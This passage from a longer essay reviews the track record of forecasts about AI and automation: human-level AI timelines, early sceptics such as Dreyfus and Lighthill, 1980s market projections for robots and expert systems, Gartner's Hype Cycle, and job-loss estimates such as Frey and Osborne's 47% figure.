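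The second theory is that forecasters always place AI about 20 years away because that is soon enough to be interesting but too far off for anyone to hold them to it. The predictions gave this some support, since 34 of the 95 were for 16 to 25 years ahead. But any set of forecasts has to peak somewhere, and a peak at 20 years does not show that forecasters chose the number for that reason.

Armstrong and Sotala also had a theoretical reason to expect poor forecasts. Experts judge best when they repeat the same task and quickly learn whether they were right, and nobody gets such feedback about human-level AI. Forecasting is even harder if AI depends on new insights and not just on steady work. They compared it with guessing when someone would prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers from 1859. They thought its age suggested that a proof was probably not close. The proof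 came 14 years later, in November 2026, with the help of AI.

### Two mistakes in the analysis

The study's most quoted finding, that experts and non-experts made indistinguishable predictions, was an error. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the published spreadsheet had no column for expertise. Its "expert authority" column recorded whether a prediction rested on expert intuition instead of a model or an argument, but Armstrong and Sotala had apparently read it as a list of experts.

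As a result, Good, Moravec and Kurzweil each appeared on both sides of the comparison. The AI researcher Marcus Hutter counted as a non-expert, while Darrach, who wrote the Life article, counted as an expert. Both authors accepted the correction. In *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, Sotala (2016) blamed a misunderstanding about how he had coded the data, and pointed out that Grace could find the mistake only because the data were public.

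Grace reports that Armstrong then counted the predictions again by type of forecaster. In the table, "AGI researchers" are people who work specifically on artificial general intelligence, another name for human-level AI.

| Group | Predicted AI in 10–25 years | Predicted AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
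| Everyone else | 13% | 50% |

The groups are small, but they clearly differ. This difference does not prove that expertise helps, because people who expect human-level AI soon are more likely to choose to work on it. AGI researchers may have been optimistic before they became experts.

The second mistake concerned 15 predictions that had already failed. Their timelines to human-level AI looked much like those in the whole collection, and Armstrong and Sotala took this as a sign that recent forecasts probably had the same faults. AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* objects that failed predictions are a biased sample, because forecasts with short timelines fail first.

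If three people in each of 1980, 1990 and 2000 had predicted AI in 10, 20 and 30 years respectively, all three 10-year forecasts would have failed by the end of 2010, but only two of the 20-year forecasts and one of the 30-year forecasts. The failed forecasts would have a shorter average wait than the full set, even though people's forecasting habits never changed. If the waits in real failed forecasts resemble those in the full set, later forecasters must have predicted shorter waits than earlier ones, which is nearly the opposite of what Armstrong and Sotala concluded.

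AI Impacts found that predictions made before and after 2000 put human-level AI a similar number of years away. But all six predictions made before 1980 put it less than 30 years away, which would happen by chance less than 2% of the time if they came from the same distribution as the rest.

The collection was also narrow. AI Impacts removed duplicates, survey results and predictions about other things, added a few that were missing, and ended up with 65. By Muehlhauser's count, 46 of those came from the earliest AI scientists, a close-knit group of 1990s futurists, or a single series of interviews in 2011 and 2012. People who volunteer predictions also tend to have something exciting to say. AI Impacts found that similar people who answered surveys gave dates roughly a decade later.

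Despite these faults, the median forecast in the collection, which was 2030 both before and after the corrections, looks reasonable given what AI can do in late 2026. Many of those who expected human-level AI to take more than 75 years now look much too cautious. But the forecasters don't deserve much credit yet, because if people predict "20 years" in every decade, the last of them will be right without knowing any more than the others did.

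### The record of the sceptics

Sceptics have an advantage over optimists when forecasts are scored, because they seldom give dates. A claim that computers will never do something can be disproved but never conclusively confirmed. It is fairer to judge what sceptics said about the methods of their time separately from what they said about the limits of machines.

Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher then at MIT, wrote the most substantial early critique, *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, for RAND in 1965. He observed that early successes in translation and problem-solving had soon stalled. He argued that people ignore most possibilities without considering them and use context to interpret ambiguous phrases, whereas programs had to work through explicit rules and options. Muehlhauser expected the report to be weak but judged it largely correct, and for roughly the right reasons. Armstrong,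 Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, also thought Dreyfus very prescient. They add that AI's founders should have been the more reliable forecasters by any reasonable measure available at the time.

Dreyfus was less accurate about the limits of computers. He often wrote that a task was impossible for a "digital computer", and he thought major progress would need a different sort of machine. Today's AI systems are neural networks, loosely inspired by the brain, but they run on digital chips. In his defense, Muehlhauser points out that Dreyfus sometimes made clear he meant computers programmed with the methods of the day. That claim was right, but readers could easily have thought he meant all digital computers.

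Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, made better forecasts than Dreyfus or the optimists. In 1961 he described neural networks well when he suggested that recognising patterns and translating languages might require a machine whose components worked together in groups, with none having a simple job of its own. Two years later he wrote that he expected no spectacular results from simulated nerve cells for a decade or two, barring a breakthrough in brain science, and that machines smarter than people were "a long way in the future".

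John Pierce of Bell Labs, who said he was no expert on computers, was also unconvinced. When Minsky offered to bet that a computer of the day could eventually read handwriting faster than a person, Pierce asked how long he would have to wait. He later chaired the committee that reported in 1966 that machine translation of general scientific text was not "in immediate prospect". This modest claim about the near future held for decades. The US government responded to the report by cancelling its funding for translation projects.

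James Lighthill, an applied mathematician, reviewed artificial intelligence research for Britain's Science Research Council in 1973. His main technical objection was the "combinatorial explosion", in which the number of possibilities multiplies with each step a program looks ahead. With 30 options at every step, six steps give 729 million sequences. Michie, who worked on machine intelligence at Edinburgh, agreed that this was a basic problem for the field but thought stored knowledge could overcome it. His best example was DENDRAL, a program that identified chemicals. For one compound, it cut 11.4 million possible structures to 22,366 by using one kind of measurement, and to a single structure by adding another.

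Lighthill was right that the programs of 1973 would not scale up to everyday problems, and adding knowledge by hand did not change that. But the combinatorial explosion that limited them was not a permanent barrier. Go has far more possible positions than chess, and in 1997 the astrophysicist Piet Hut thought it might be a hundred years before a computer beat the best human players. It took 19 years, because programs learned from examples which moves to ignore. The British government had long since used Lighthill's report to justify ending support for AI research at all but two universities.

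Arguments that machine intelligence is impossible in principle have fared worst. In 1961 the philosopher John Lucas used a theorem by Kurt Gödel to argue that no machine can equal a human mind. The theorem shows that any consistent formal system able to express arithmetic contains true statements it cannot prove, and Lucas argued that people can see that such statements are true. Armstrong and Sotala reply that this treats a real computer program as a perfectly logical system when it may be more like a fallible person. AI systems now prove theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades, so Gödel's result does not prevent machines from doing research mathematics.

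Critics have also underestimated how much a machine could learn from text. Michie described a pair of sentences in which councillors refuse some women a permit for a demonstration "because they feared violence" or "because they advocated revolution". Working out who "they" are takes knowledge of politics and society, and he concluded that only systems with such knowledge could translate properly. He was right that the knowledge was needed, but programmers didn't have to write it in. By about 2019, language models trained on large amounts of text could answer most questions of this kind.

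In January 2022, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, said that a model trained only on text would never learn that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table. Within about a year, language models were correctly answering that the object would move.

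## Market forecasts for office automation, robots and expert systems

From the 1970s onwards, market analysts sold forecasts of how many machines customers would buy over the next five or ten years. Most were deployment forecasts, with numbers and dates precise enough to check. A company deciding whether to build robots or buy word processors needed this information and had little use for a predicted date for human-level AI.

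### How analysts build a market forecast

Analysts start with the installed base, meaning the number of machines already in use, or with the current year's sales. They then ask buyers what they plan to purchase, or vendors what they expect to sell, and use the answers to choose a growth rate. The forecast follows by compounding:

future level = present level × (1 + growth rate)ⁿ

where n is the number of years. Suppose sales are $10 million today. After ten years they reach about $62 million at 20% annual growth and about $201 million at 35%. The second forecast is more than three times the first, although a handful of enthusiastic interviews could easily move an analyst from 20% to 35%.

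When a forecast starts from a small base, even a small change in the assumed growth rate matters. The economists Hunt and Hunt (1983), in *Human Resource Implications of Robotics*, started from 6,800 American robots at the end of 1982. Growth of 30% a year gave 55,470 by the end of 1990, and growth of 40% gave 100,354. Hunt and Hunt therefore refused to publish a single-figure forecast.

Some analysts use an S-shaped adoption curve instead of a constant growth rate, because growth slows as a market fills up. In the most common version, the growth rate is r × (1 − N/K), where N is the number of machines in use, K is the number in use once every likely buyer has one, and r is the growth rate at the start. While N is much smaller than K, the growth rate stays close to r whatever the value of K. Analysts can therefore learn almost nothing about the final size of the market from early sales, and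 have to guess it.

The starting figure can be just as doubtful. In the early 1980s, most estimates of the American market for factory automation were below $5 billion a year, but the consultancy Arthur D. Little put it at more than $24 billion, including $11.5 billion of "computing technology".

### The office of the future

In June 1975 Business Week asked equipment makers and consultants about the office of the future. George Pake, the head of Xerox's Palo Alto Research Center, said that by 1995 he would call up files and mail on a display terminal with a keyboard on his desk. According to the extract reprinted by Afflictor, Vincent Giuliano of Arthur D. Little expected business use of paper for records and correspondence to be declining by 1980, and most record-handling to be electronic by 1990.

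Pake was right, since networked computers and email were common in large offices by 1995. Giuliano was wrong about paper, since worldwide use of office paper more than doubled between 1980 and 2000, according to Allwork.Space's *Is the Paperless Office Back on Track?* (2013). Better printers and copiers made it easy to print documents in bulk, and many people still preferred to read on paper. Pake had said only that he didn't know how much printed paper he would want, though American Heritage's *The Myth of the Paperless Office* (2025) lists him among those who predicted the paperless office.

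Lecht (1981) predicted a slower change, with offices still using paper in the 1980s, using less in the 1990s and using virtually none in the 21st century. Office paper use in rich countries began to fall after about 2000, roughly a decade later than he expected, and offices still use plenty of paper.

Forecasters also misjudged who would profit. The president of the equipment maker Inforex predicted in the same Business Week article that IBM and Xerox would "dictate the future because of their marketing power," according to Business Insider. Xerox never turned its early lead in office computers into a large business, and IBM lost control of the personal computer to Microsoft, Intel and cheaper manufacturers.

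Office automation affected clerical jobs more slowly than many people feared. Haigh (2006) writes in *Remembering the Office of the Future* that "word processing" arrived in American offices in 1970 as a plan for reorganising typists and only later came to mean editing text on a computer. Clerical employment meanwhile kept growing. Hunt and Hunt (1986) found in *Clerical Employment and Technological Change* that clerical workers rose from 12% of employed Americans in 1950 to 19.6% in 1980.

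They also split the increase of about 4 million clerical jobs between 1972 and 1982 into three parts. Growth of the whole economy accounted for about 3 million. Another 600,000 came from the expansion of industries that employ many clerks, such as finance. At most 450,000 came from a rise in clerks' share of jobs within industries, which office automation should have reduced. That share fell in finance, but the industry grew so fast that it still hired more clerks.

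By 1986, the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) had predicted that clerical jobs would grow about as fast as other jobs, while three academic studies had predicted that automation would have a much greater effect. Hunt and Hunt agreed with the BLS. They argued that the two most pessimistic studies assumed a revolution in office technology but no change in demand, even though cheaper office work would lower prices and create new services.

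They were right that clerical employment would not fall significantly in the following decade. But they also found it "extremely difficult to believe" that clerical jobs could grow much more slowly than employment as a whole, and that is what happened. Between 1983 and 1996, clerical jobs grew by roughly an eighth and all jobs by about a quarter. By the early 2020s, only about one in nine American workers had an office support job, though the job categories had changed.

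The BLS did better with a narrower forecast in a 1987 article, quoted in Clapp's *Future Jobs of the Past* (2017), which predicted that office automation would reduce the number of typists and word processors. The number of typists fell from about a million in 1980 to fewer than 50,000 by the early 2020s. The BLS had the advantage of forecasting a single task that machines were already taking over, and the number of typists had already fallen by 23% in the 1970s.

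### How many robots by 1990?

Nobody knew exactly how many robots American factories had in the early 1980s. Ayres and Miller (1981), in *The Impacts of Industrial Robots*, list estimates of 3,200 and 4,000 for December 1980. Hunt and Hunt estimated that there were about 7,000 by the end of 1982. They forecast 50,000 to 100,000 by 1990 and collected five other forecasts. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Playing Catch-Up in the Robotics Race* (1991) gives the actual number as 37,000 in September 1991.

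| Forecaster | US robots expected by about 1990 | Multiple of the actual number |
|---|---|---|
| Joseph Engelberger, president of the robot maker Unimation | 150,000 | 4.1 |
| Delphi survey by the University of Michigan and the Society of Manufacturing Engineers | 150,000 | 4.1 |
| Laura Conigliaro, investment analyst | 122,000 | 3.3 |
| Paul Aron, Daiwa Securities | 94,000–95,000 | 2.5–2.6 |
| Robot Institute of America, the trade association | 75,000–100,000 | 2.0–2.7 |
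| Hunt and Hunt | 50,000–100,000 | 1.4–2.7 |

All six forecasts were too high, including the bottom of Hunt and Hunt's range. Engelberger had assumed growth of 35% a year, but the actual rate from 1982 to 1991 was a little over 20%. The stock of robots passed 50,000 around the end of 1994, when the trade association counted 53,000, according to WardsAuto's *Record robot sales* (1995). Assembly's *Robotics Industry Had a Record 2005* reports about 158,000, so the highest forecasts came true about 15 years late.

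Surveying robot buyers did not produce a better forecast: as many as 90% of the participants in the Delphi survey came from companies that used robots, and their forecast tied for the highest. General Motors, the largest customer, had 302 robots in 1980 and planned to have 14,000 by 1990. It planned to use 5,000 of those for assembly, but it had only 17 assembly robots in 1980, and the work still required better technology. A later estimate was 20,000, and in 1985 a GM manager said that the company had raised that too, according to the Los Angeles Times' *GM Venture Now No. 1 in Robotics*.

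Then GM, which had accounted for 40% of the American robot market, cut back. Tech Monitor reported that robot sales fell from 6,748 in 1985 to 5,713 in 1986, and many of the leading manufacturers stayed away from the industry's next trade show. A buyer's plans are useful information, but when one company makes up so much of the market, a forecast based on its plans depends almost entirely on whether that company carries them out.

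Even past sales were uncertain. Tech Monitor reported the trade association's figure for 1985 as $483 million. In an interview that Tech Monitor also covered, the association's president, Eric Mittelstadt, put 1985 sales at about $600 million and said 1986 sales had matched that. In 1991 the Los Angeles Times cited the same association for a figure of $388 million in 1985 orders. The three figures may cover different products and companies, but anyone projecting sales from 1985 could have started from any of them.

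A weak economy does not explain the shortfall. Hunt and Hunt's low forecast assumed economic growth of 2% a year, and their high one assumed 3.5%. Actual growth averaged about 4% from 1983 to 1990, yet the number of robots did not reach even the low forecast.

The U.S. Commerce Department's *National Security Assessment of the U.S. Robotics Industry* gives several reasons for weak American demand. Early American robots were often too complicated, and customers expected unrealistic gains in productivity. Japan, Sweden and West Germany were short of labour, while American manufacturers had plenty of unskilled and semi-skilled workers who cost less than robots. Robots were also hard to integrate with older factory machinery. Shipments by American robot makers fell by a third between 1984 and 1989, while imports doubled. Domestic shipments and imports together came to a little over $300 million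 in each of those years, before subtracting exports. Optimists had hoped for as much as $4 billion in sales by 1990, according to Time.

Forecasters could have used the earlier spread of numerically controlled machine tools, which cut metal by following a program, as a base rate. These tools were about as common in 1965 as robots were in 1982. Hunt and Hunt report that the number of tools grew from 8,100 in 1965 to 26,700 eight years later. At the same pace, there would have been about 23,000 robots by 1990. That is below the actual figure of 37,000, but closer to it than any of the five rival forecasts. Hunt and Hunt used the history of these tools to warn against expecting rapid change, but they still assumed that robots would spread much faster than the tools had.

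### Robots and factory jobs

Ayres and Miller of Carnegie Mellon University asked companies what share of the jobs in various occupations robots could do. The 16 responses differed widely. For painters, the estimates for robots already on sale ranged from 30% to 100% of jobs, with a weighted average of 44%. For assemblers, the weighted average was 10% for robots already on sale and 30% for future robots with simple senses.

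Ayres and Miller extended these answers to all of manufacturing. They estimated that, of 8 million machine operators and similar workers, existing robots could eventually replace about 1 million and robots with senses about 3 million. They thought this would take at least twenty years. They also wrote that it was "conceivable" that robots would replace almost all of these workers by 2025.

Hunt and Hunt objected that this was a theoretical maximum with no definite date, and that it relied on the doubtful assumption that factories in different industries worked much the same way. They started instead from the number of robots companies were likely to buy. They expected 100,000 to 200,000 jobs to disappear by 1990, or about two per robot, mostly without layoffs because enough workers would leave voluntarily. At that ratio, the 37,000 robots of 1991 would have replaced about 74,000 workers.

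Hunt and Hunt had the better method for a dated forecast, because robots displace workers only when companies buy them. Ayres and Miller were estimating what robots could do, and "conceivable" is too weak a word to score as right or wrong. Still, American factories employed well over a million assemblers in 2025, so nothing close to full replacement had happened. Despite their largest estimates, Ayres and Miller called the transition "hardly catastrophic" for the country, provided that new workers trained for other jobs.

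Some predictions of the jobs robots would create were wilder than predictions of the jobs they would eliminate. The futurists Cetron and O'Toole expected as many as 1.5 million robot technicians in the United States by 1990. Even with 150,000 robots, that would have been ten technicians per robot. Hunt and Hunt expected robots to create 32,000 to 64,000 jobs, including those at suppliers and users. They estimated that robot manufacturers already employed roughly 2,000 people in 1982, but the U.S. Commerce Department reported that the surviving manufacturers employed 1,345 in 1989.

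### Expert systems

Expert systems, the rule-based programs that revived commercial interest in AI in the early 1980s, saved some companies money. Digital Equipment Corporation used one called R1 to configure customers' computer orders. By 1986 it was saving the company an estimated $40 million a year, according to a textbook history quoted by Muehlhauser. DuPont had 100 expert systems in use by 1988 and was saving about $10 million a year.

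In *Information Services Markets Artificial Intelligence 1985-1990* (1985), the market research firm INPUT forecast that American spending on AI software and services would grow by 50% a year, from $115 million in 1985 to $885 million in 1990. One section is headed "A.I. Market Exploding". INPUT had interviewed vendors, who stood to gain from such growth, and read more than twenty publications. It also identified serious obstacles. A development package could cost $80,000, plus $30,000 for a computer to run it, and few people knew how to turn an expert's knowledge into rules.

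The consultancy DM Data made a similar forecast for expert systems alone, expecting revenue to rise from $74 million in 1985 to $570 million in 1989 and $810 million in 1990. The Los Angeles Times' *Software Gang Puts 'Experts' in the Office* reported these figures in 1986 and warned that long-range projections for promising technologies had often been much too optimistic.

Cutter Information Corp.'s *Where Does the U.S. Expert Systems Market Stand Now?* (1990) compares 1989 sales of software tools for building expert systems with the company's own forecast. Cutter made this comparison each January in its newsletter for managers who used expert systems. It had predicted sales of 7,000 mid-sized tools for 1989, and vendors sold about 4,500. It had predicted sales of 400 tools for mainframe computers, and vendors sold about 237. Sales of cheap tools for personal computers also fell short of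 the forecast.

More than half of the error in the forecast for mid-sized tools came from the starting figure. Cutter first thought that American customers bought 4,500 in 1988, but later found that some of those sales were European and the true figure was 3,500. Its forecast of 7,000 implied growth of 56% from the original figure. The same growth from 3,500 would have given about 5,400, which is much closer to the actual result.

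Mid-sized and mainframe tools together earned about $52 million in 1989, less than a tenth of DM Data's forecast for the whole industry. The comparison is inexact because the industry also sold other software, training and consulting, and INPUT expected services to bring in well over half of all AI revenue. But even if everything else earned three times as much as these tools, the total would be only about $200 million.

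Cutter acknowledged that its staff collected figures from vendors, checked them against other estimates and then "massaged" them until they seemed more or less consistent. When better information turned up, the staff usually found that they had guessed a little high. Vendors were less willing to share their sales figures after the poor results of 1989, so vendor surveys may be least reliable when a market turns.

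The decline hit suppliers harder than users. Several vendors went out of business in 1987 and 1988, and makers of specialised computers for Lisp, the main programming language of AI research, lost customers to ordinary computers. Yet Cutter Information Corp. found that corporate users were growing steadily more confident. It counted several hundred large or mid-sized systems of strategic importance in use, and several thousand smaller ones. Analysts had seen that the programs were useful but wrongly assumed that selling the tools would become a big business.

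The verdict also depends on what counts as AI. According to the history Muehlhauser quotes, the AI industry grew from a few million dollars in 1980 to billions in 1988, a total that includes robots, vision systems and specialised hardware. By that definition, INPUT's figure of $885 million was far too low.

### Japan's Fifth Generation project

Fear of Japan helped inflate these expectations. In 1981 the Japanese government announced the Fifth Generation project, a ten-year plan to build computers that could reason and understand ordinary language. American companies responded with a joint research venture, and Britain restored much of the AI funding it had cut in the 1970s. INPUT listed the Japanese project first among the factors that would help the AI market grow, because Americans saw it as a threat to their computer industry.

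The project ended in the early 1990s after spending about $400 million. Its engineers built working parallel computers, which carried out many steps of logical reasoning at once, and trained a generation of researchers. But the machines could not converse or translate as planned, and ordinary computers had become so fast that few companies wanted specialized ones. The government offered the software free to anyone. The project's planners correctly predicted that parallel computing would matter to AI, but today's systems use it to train neural networks rather than to apply logical rules.

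Some AI researchers anticipated the disappointment. At a 1984 conference panel, Drew McDermott warned of an "AI Winter" if the field did not restrain public expectations. He gave no date, but he described the market's likely failure before INPUT and DM Data published their forecasts.

### Gartner's Hype Cycle

The boom and bust in expert systems resembles the first half of the Hype Cycle, the best-known chart in technology forecasting, which the research and advisory company Gartner introduced in 1995. The chart plots expectations, which early versions called visibility, against time. The curve climbs from an "innovation trigger" to a "peak of inflated expectations", drops into a "trough of disillusionment", then rises up a "slope of enlightenment" to a "plateau of productivity".

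Gartner's analysts place each technology on the Hype Cycle curve by judgement. The curve has the same shape every year and is not plotted from data. A position near the peak therefore combines an opinion about the present with an assumption that disappointment and recovery will follow. A symbol beside each technology shows whether Gartner expects it to reach the plateau in less than two years, two to five, five to ten, or more than ten, and this is the easiest part for outsiders to check. In 2014, for example, Gartner put consumer 3D printing five to ten years from mainstream use, but ten years later few households owned a 3D printer.

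Dedehayir and Steinert (2016), in *The hype cycle model*, reviewed the academic research and looked for the cycle in Gartner's own reports. They found inconsistencies in how technologies moved along the curve and suggested that researchers study hype without assuming this pattern. The same year, the investor Michael Mullany reviewed Gartner's annual charts of emerging technologies since 2000. Of more than 200 technologies, over 50 appeared in only one year, and only a handful moved through the stages roughly as the curve implies. Some important technologies never appeared on the charts.

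A technology can disappear from the chart without having failed, because Gartner sometimes renames technologies or moves them to more specialised charts. But The Economist reached a similar conclusion in 2024, estimating that perhaps a fifth of new technologies go through the full cycle and that six in ten of those that fall into the trough never recover. Buyers can use the chart as a reminder that excitement often runs ahead of results, but it gives investors little reason to expect a disappointing technology to recover.

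In October 2014 Gartner's head of research, Peter Sondergaard, predicted that software, robots and smart machines would take over one in three jobs by 2025. US payroll employment instead rose from about 140 million to almost 160 million over that period, and unemployment was below 5% in 2025. Rising employment does not by itself disprove the forecast, because new jobs can replace old ones. But losing a third of all jobs in eleven years would have caused enormous shifts between occupations, and most of the large occupations of 2014, such as nurses, cashiers, drivers and office clerks, still employed millions of people in 2025.

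## Forecasts of jobs lost to automation

The debate over automation and jobs began soon after companies bought their first computers, long before Gartner forecast that machines would take over one in three jobs. In March 1964 the Ad Hoc Committee on the Triple Revolution (1964), a group of academics, writers and activists, sent President Lyndon Johnson a memorandum about upheavals in weapons, civil rights and "cybernation", its name for the spread of computers that run self-regulating machinery.

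### Two views of automation in the 1960s

The committee expected cybernation to break the link between jobs and incomes. According to *Own The Machine*, a magazine article from the same year, the committee argued that machines would do so much of the productive work that human labour would earn less and less. Factories could then make plenty of goods, but people without wages could not buy them. The committee wanted the government to give every family an adequate income as a right, in place of welfare and unemployment benefit, and to pay for public works and cheap housing. Monthly Review's *Beyond Automation* (1964) went further, arguing that incomes depended on employment while rising productivity depended on eliminating human labour, and that capitalism could not resolve this conflict.

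The committee, like the RAND panel that reported in the same year, had some reason to worry about unemployment, which had averaged more than 5% in every year since 1958. *Cybernation and Human Rights* (Theobald, 1968) reports that the rate in 1963 was 17% among teenagers and 27% among Black teenagers. In 1962 nearly 4% of the labour force wanted full-time work but could find only part-time jobs. These figures do not show that automation was the cause.

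Later in 1964 Congress created the National Commission on Technology, Automation, and Economic Progress. Its members included Daniel Bell, the economist Robert Solow, the union leader Walter Reuther and the head of IBM, Thomas Watson Jr. The commission reported in 1966 that productivity was growing faster than before the war, but not nearly fast enough to make human labour obsolete. It blamed unemployment at the time on weak demand. If output per worker rises by 2.5% a year and the labour force by 1.5%, the economy has to grow by about 4% a year to keep the unemployment rate steady. Faster automation raises the growth needed, but governments can respond by cutting taxes or spending more.

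The commission's forecast was much more accurate. The commission published Bureau of Labor Statistics projections that employment would grow by about a quarter between 1964 and 1975, to nearly 89 million. Actual employment was about 86 million in 1975, a recession year, and reached 89 million a year later. According to the bureau, public concern about automation faded when growth picked up in the late 1960s and unemployment fell to 3.5%.

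The Vietnam War helped by increasing government spending and taking young men out of the civilian labour market. The committee was partly right. The share of American men aged 25 to 54 who were neither working nor looking for work rose from about 3% in 1964 to about 11% in the mid-2020s, though economists disagree about how much of the rise was due to technology rather than trade, disability benefits or criminal records. The two groups disagreed more about the future than about policy, since the commission also proposed a minimum income and public jobs for people whom growth left behind.

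### Rifkin's *The End of Work*

The American activist Jeremy Rifkin revived the committee's argument in *The End of Work* (1995). He claimed that machines could replace more than 90 million of the 124 million workers in the American labour force. He accepted that earlier waves of automation had not caused lasting mass unemployment, because workers had moved from farms to factories, and later from factories to offices and shops. But he argued that computers were now automating offices and shops too, and that the one growing sector, knowledge work, would employ only a small elite.

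The number of Americans with jobs rose after Rifkin's forecast, from about 125 million in 1995 to 137 million in 2000, when unemployment was 4%, and to more than 160 million by the mid-2020s. Most of the new jobs were in services, such as health care and restaurants, that Rifkin had expected to automate or stay small. He was right that American factory employment would shrink. It fell from about 17 million to under 13 million, although imports account for part of the fall. He also repeated an estimate that less than 2% of the world's workers would still be in factories by 2020, but the true share was about 14%.

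The figure of 90 million had no date more specific than "in the years ahead", and the word "potentially" made it a claim about what machines could do. It therefore can't count as a failed employment forecast, though most readers surely took it as a forecast of employment. The better-known estimates that followed are ambiguous in the same way.

### When higher productivity costs jobs

A machine that lets one person do the work of two does not necessarily halve the number of jobs, because cheaper products sell in larger quantities. Suppose labour is the only cost of a product and competition passes every saving on to customers. If workers become k times as productive, the price falls to 1/k of its old level, and the number of jobs in the industry changes by a factor of

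k^(ε − 1)

where ε is the price elasticity of demand, which measures how strongly sales respond to price. If productivity doubles and ε is 1.5, sales rise 2.8-fold and jobs rise by 41%. If ε is 0.5, sales rise by only 41% and jobs fall by 29%. Farming lost most of its workers in the second way, because people can eat only so much.

The smaller the share of a job that a machine takes over, the less sales must rise to keep everyone employed. If it does a task that filled 30% of each worker's day, a 43% rise in sales is enough (1 ÷ 0.7 ≈ 1.43). Workers may also fill the time with other tasks. The Bureau of Labor Statistics gives the example of warehouses, where automation may lower retail prices and expand online shopping, so that total employment rises even though each warehouse needs fewer people. It adds that demand no longer offsets the lost jobs if it levels off while automation continues.

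An industry can shed workers without reducing total employment. If its products become cheaper, customers can spend the savings on other things, which someone has to produce. Economists use the term "lump of labour fallacy" for the belief that the amount of work is fixed.

Total employment can still fall. If people or governments save the money instead of spending it, demand will be too low, as the 1966 commission found. Displaced workers may also live in the wrong place or lack the skills for the new jobs. The most serious case, which Rifkin had in mind, is that machines can do the new jobs too. Comparative advantage, as Simon described it, gives people some protection while machines are scarce, but if machines become cheap and plentiful enough, the wage at which a person can compete may be too low to live on. Past employment figures are a limited guide to that case because no earlier machine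 could do most of the new jobs it helped create.

### How Frey and Osborne reached 47%

The most famous modern estimate is that 47% of American jobs are at high risk of automation. Carl Benedikt Frey, an economist at Oxford, and Michael Osborne, a machine learning researcher there, published it in *The Future of Employment* (2013). The figure is an exposure score, an estimate of how far machines could technically do an occupation's tasks.

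Frey and Osborne started from O*NET, a US government database that describes the tasks and skills in each occupation. At a workshop, they and a group of machine learning researchers considered whether computer-controlled equipment of the day could do every task in an occupation, given enough data. They labelled the 70 occupations they felt surest about, using 1 for yes and 0 for no. Coelli and Borland (2019) report in *Behind the headline number* that 37 of the 70 got a 1. These included cashiers, taxi drivers, loan officers and accountants. Those that got a 0 included surgeons, judges, waiters and hotel cleaners.

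Frey and Osborne then chose nine O*NET variables to represent three "bottlenecks", or things that machines were bad at:

- Perception and manipulation: finger dexterity, manual dexterity, and work in cramped spaces.
- Creative intelligence: originality and knowledge of the fine arts.
- Social intelligence: social perceptiveness, negotiation, persuasion, and caring for others.

O*NET rates most of these by level. Screwing in a light bulb requires a low level of manual dexterity, packing oranges quickly requires a medium level, and open-heart surgery requires a high level.

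A classifier, a program that learns to sort cases from labelled examples, worked out how the nine variables related to the 70 labels. It gave each occupation a number f, which could be any size, and converted it into a probability:

P(automatable) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−f))

An f of zero gives a 50% probability of automation, an f of 3 about 95% and an f of −3 about 5%. Frey and Osborne used the classifier to estimate this probability for all 702 occupations for which they had data, covering 97% of American employment. They called occupations with a probability above 70% high risk. These accounted for 47% of employment, with 19% at medium risk and 33% at low risk.

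To test the classifier, they trained it on half of the labelled occupations and had it predict the labels of the other half, repeating this with 100 random splits. It scored 0.89 on a measure where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is random guessing. This good score shows only that the labels followed a consistent pattern. If the researchers at the workshop were consistently too optimistic about machines, the classifier's predictions would be too optimistic as well.

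Coelli and Borland think Frey and Osborne wrongly labelled some occupations as automatable. O*NET's list of tasks for accountants and auditors includes interviewing workers, advising managers and designing record-keeping systems, and it is hard to see how equipment available in 2013 could have done all of that. Frey and Osborne also assumed that the necessary data would be available, although collecting information is a large part of many skilled jobs. Their labels also don't fit the theory that occupations needing more dexterity should be harder to automate, since the classifier on average gave those occupations higher probabilities of automation.

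The estimate also depends heavily on the choice of 0.7 as the threshold, and the method gives no basis for choosing it over 0.5 or 0.9. Coelli and Borland found that 64% of jobs were at high risk with a threshold of 0.5, but only 31% with a threshold of 0.9.

### How the same scores gave 9%

In *The risk of automation for jobs in OECD countries*, Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn (2016) produced a much lower figure for the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. They argued that machines take over tasks, not occupations, and that people with the same job title do different things. Frey and Osborne gave bookkeeping clerks a 98% chance of being automatable, but only 24% of these clerks could do their work without teamwork or face-to-face contact. For retail salespeople the probability was 92%, and only 4% worked without either.

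Arntz and her colleagues used an international survey in which workers described their tasks. The survey recorded only broad groups of occupations, so several Frey and Osborne scores could apply to each American worker. They estimated how the scores related to workers' tasks and other characteristics, gave more weight to the scores that best fitted each worker, and repeated both steps until the weights stopped changing. This gave each worker an individual probability of automation. The probability was at least 70% for only 9% of American workers. In the other countries, that share ranged from 6% in South Korea and Estonia to 12% in Germany and Austria.

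Arntz and her colleagues attribute the gap between the figures to the variety of tasks within occupations. Osborne and Frey (2018), in *Automation and the future of work*, find it hard to believe that truck drivers differ so much from one another, and point out that companies simplify jobs to automate them. They also object that Arntz's method accounts for sex, education and income, so a woman with a PhD who drives a taxi appears less likely to lose her job to driverless cars than a man who has driven one for decades.

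Coelli and Borland, who also criticize the 47% estimate, doubt the OECD's explanation for its lower figure. They think the figure is lower mainly because the survey uses broad occupational groups. For example, suppose one group contains two occupations of equal size, with automation probabilities of 0.95 and 0.05. If the occupations are scored separately, half of the jobs are at high risk. If the survey data don't distinguish between them, every worker may get a probability near 0.5, and none of the jobs is counted as high risk.

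According to Hyee, a later OECD study left out the personal characteristics and put 14% of jobs in its member countries at high risk of automation, and 10% in the United States. Osborne and Frey note that the median job in that study still had a 48% chance of being automatable. All these estimates depend on the same 70 labels from one workshop, so the lower ones are not independent evidence that the risk is small.

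### What happened to the exposed jobs

Coelli and Borland compared the scores with changes in American employment between 2013 and 2018 to see whether occupations with higher scores did worse than others. They did not expect the scores to predict these changes exactly, because employment also depends on many things besides technology.

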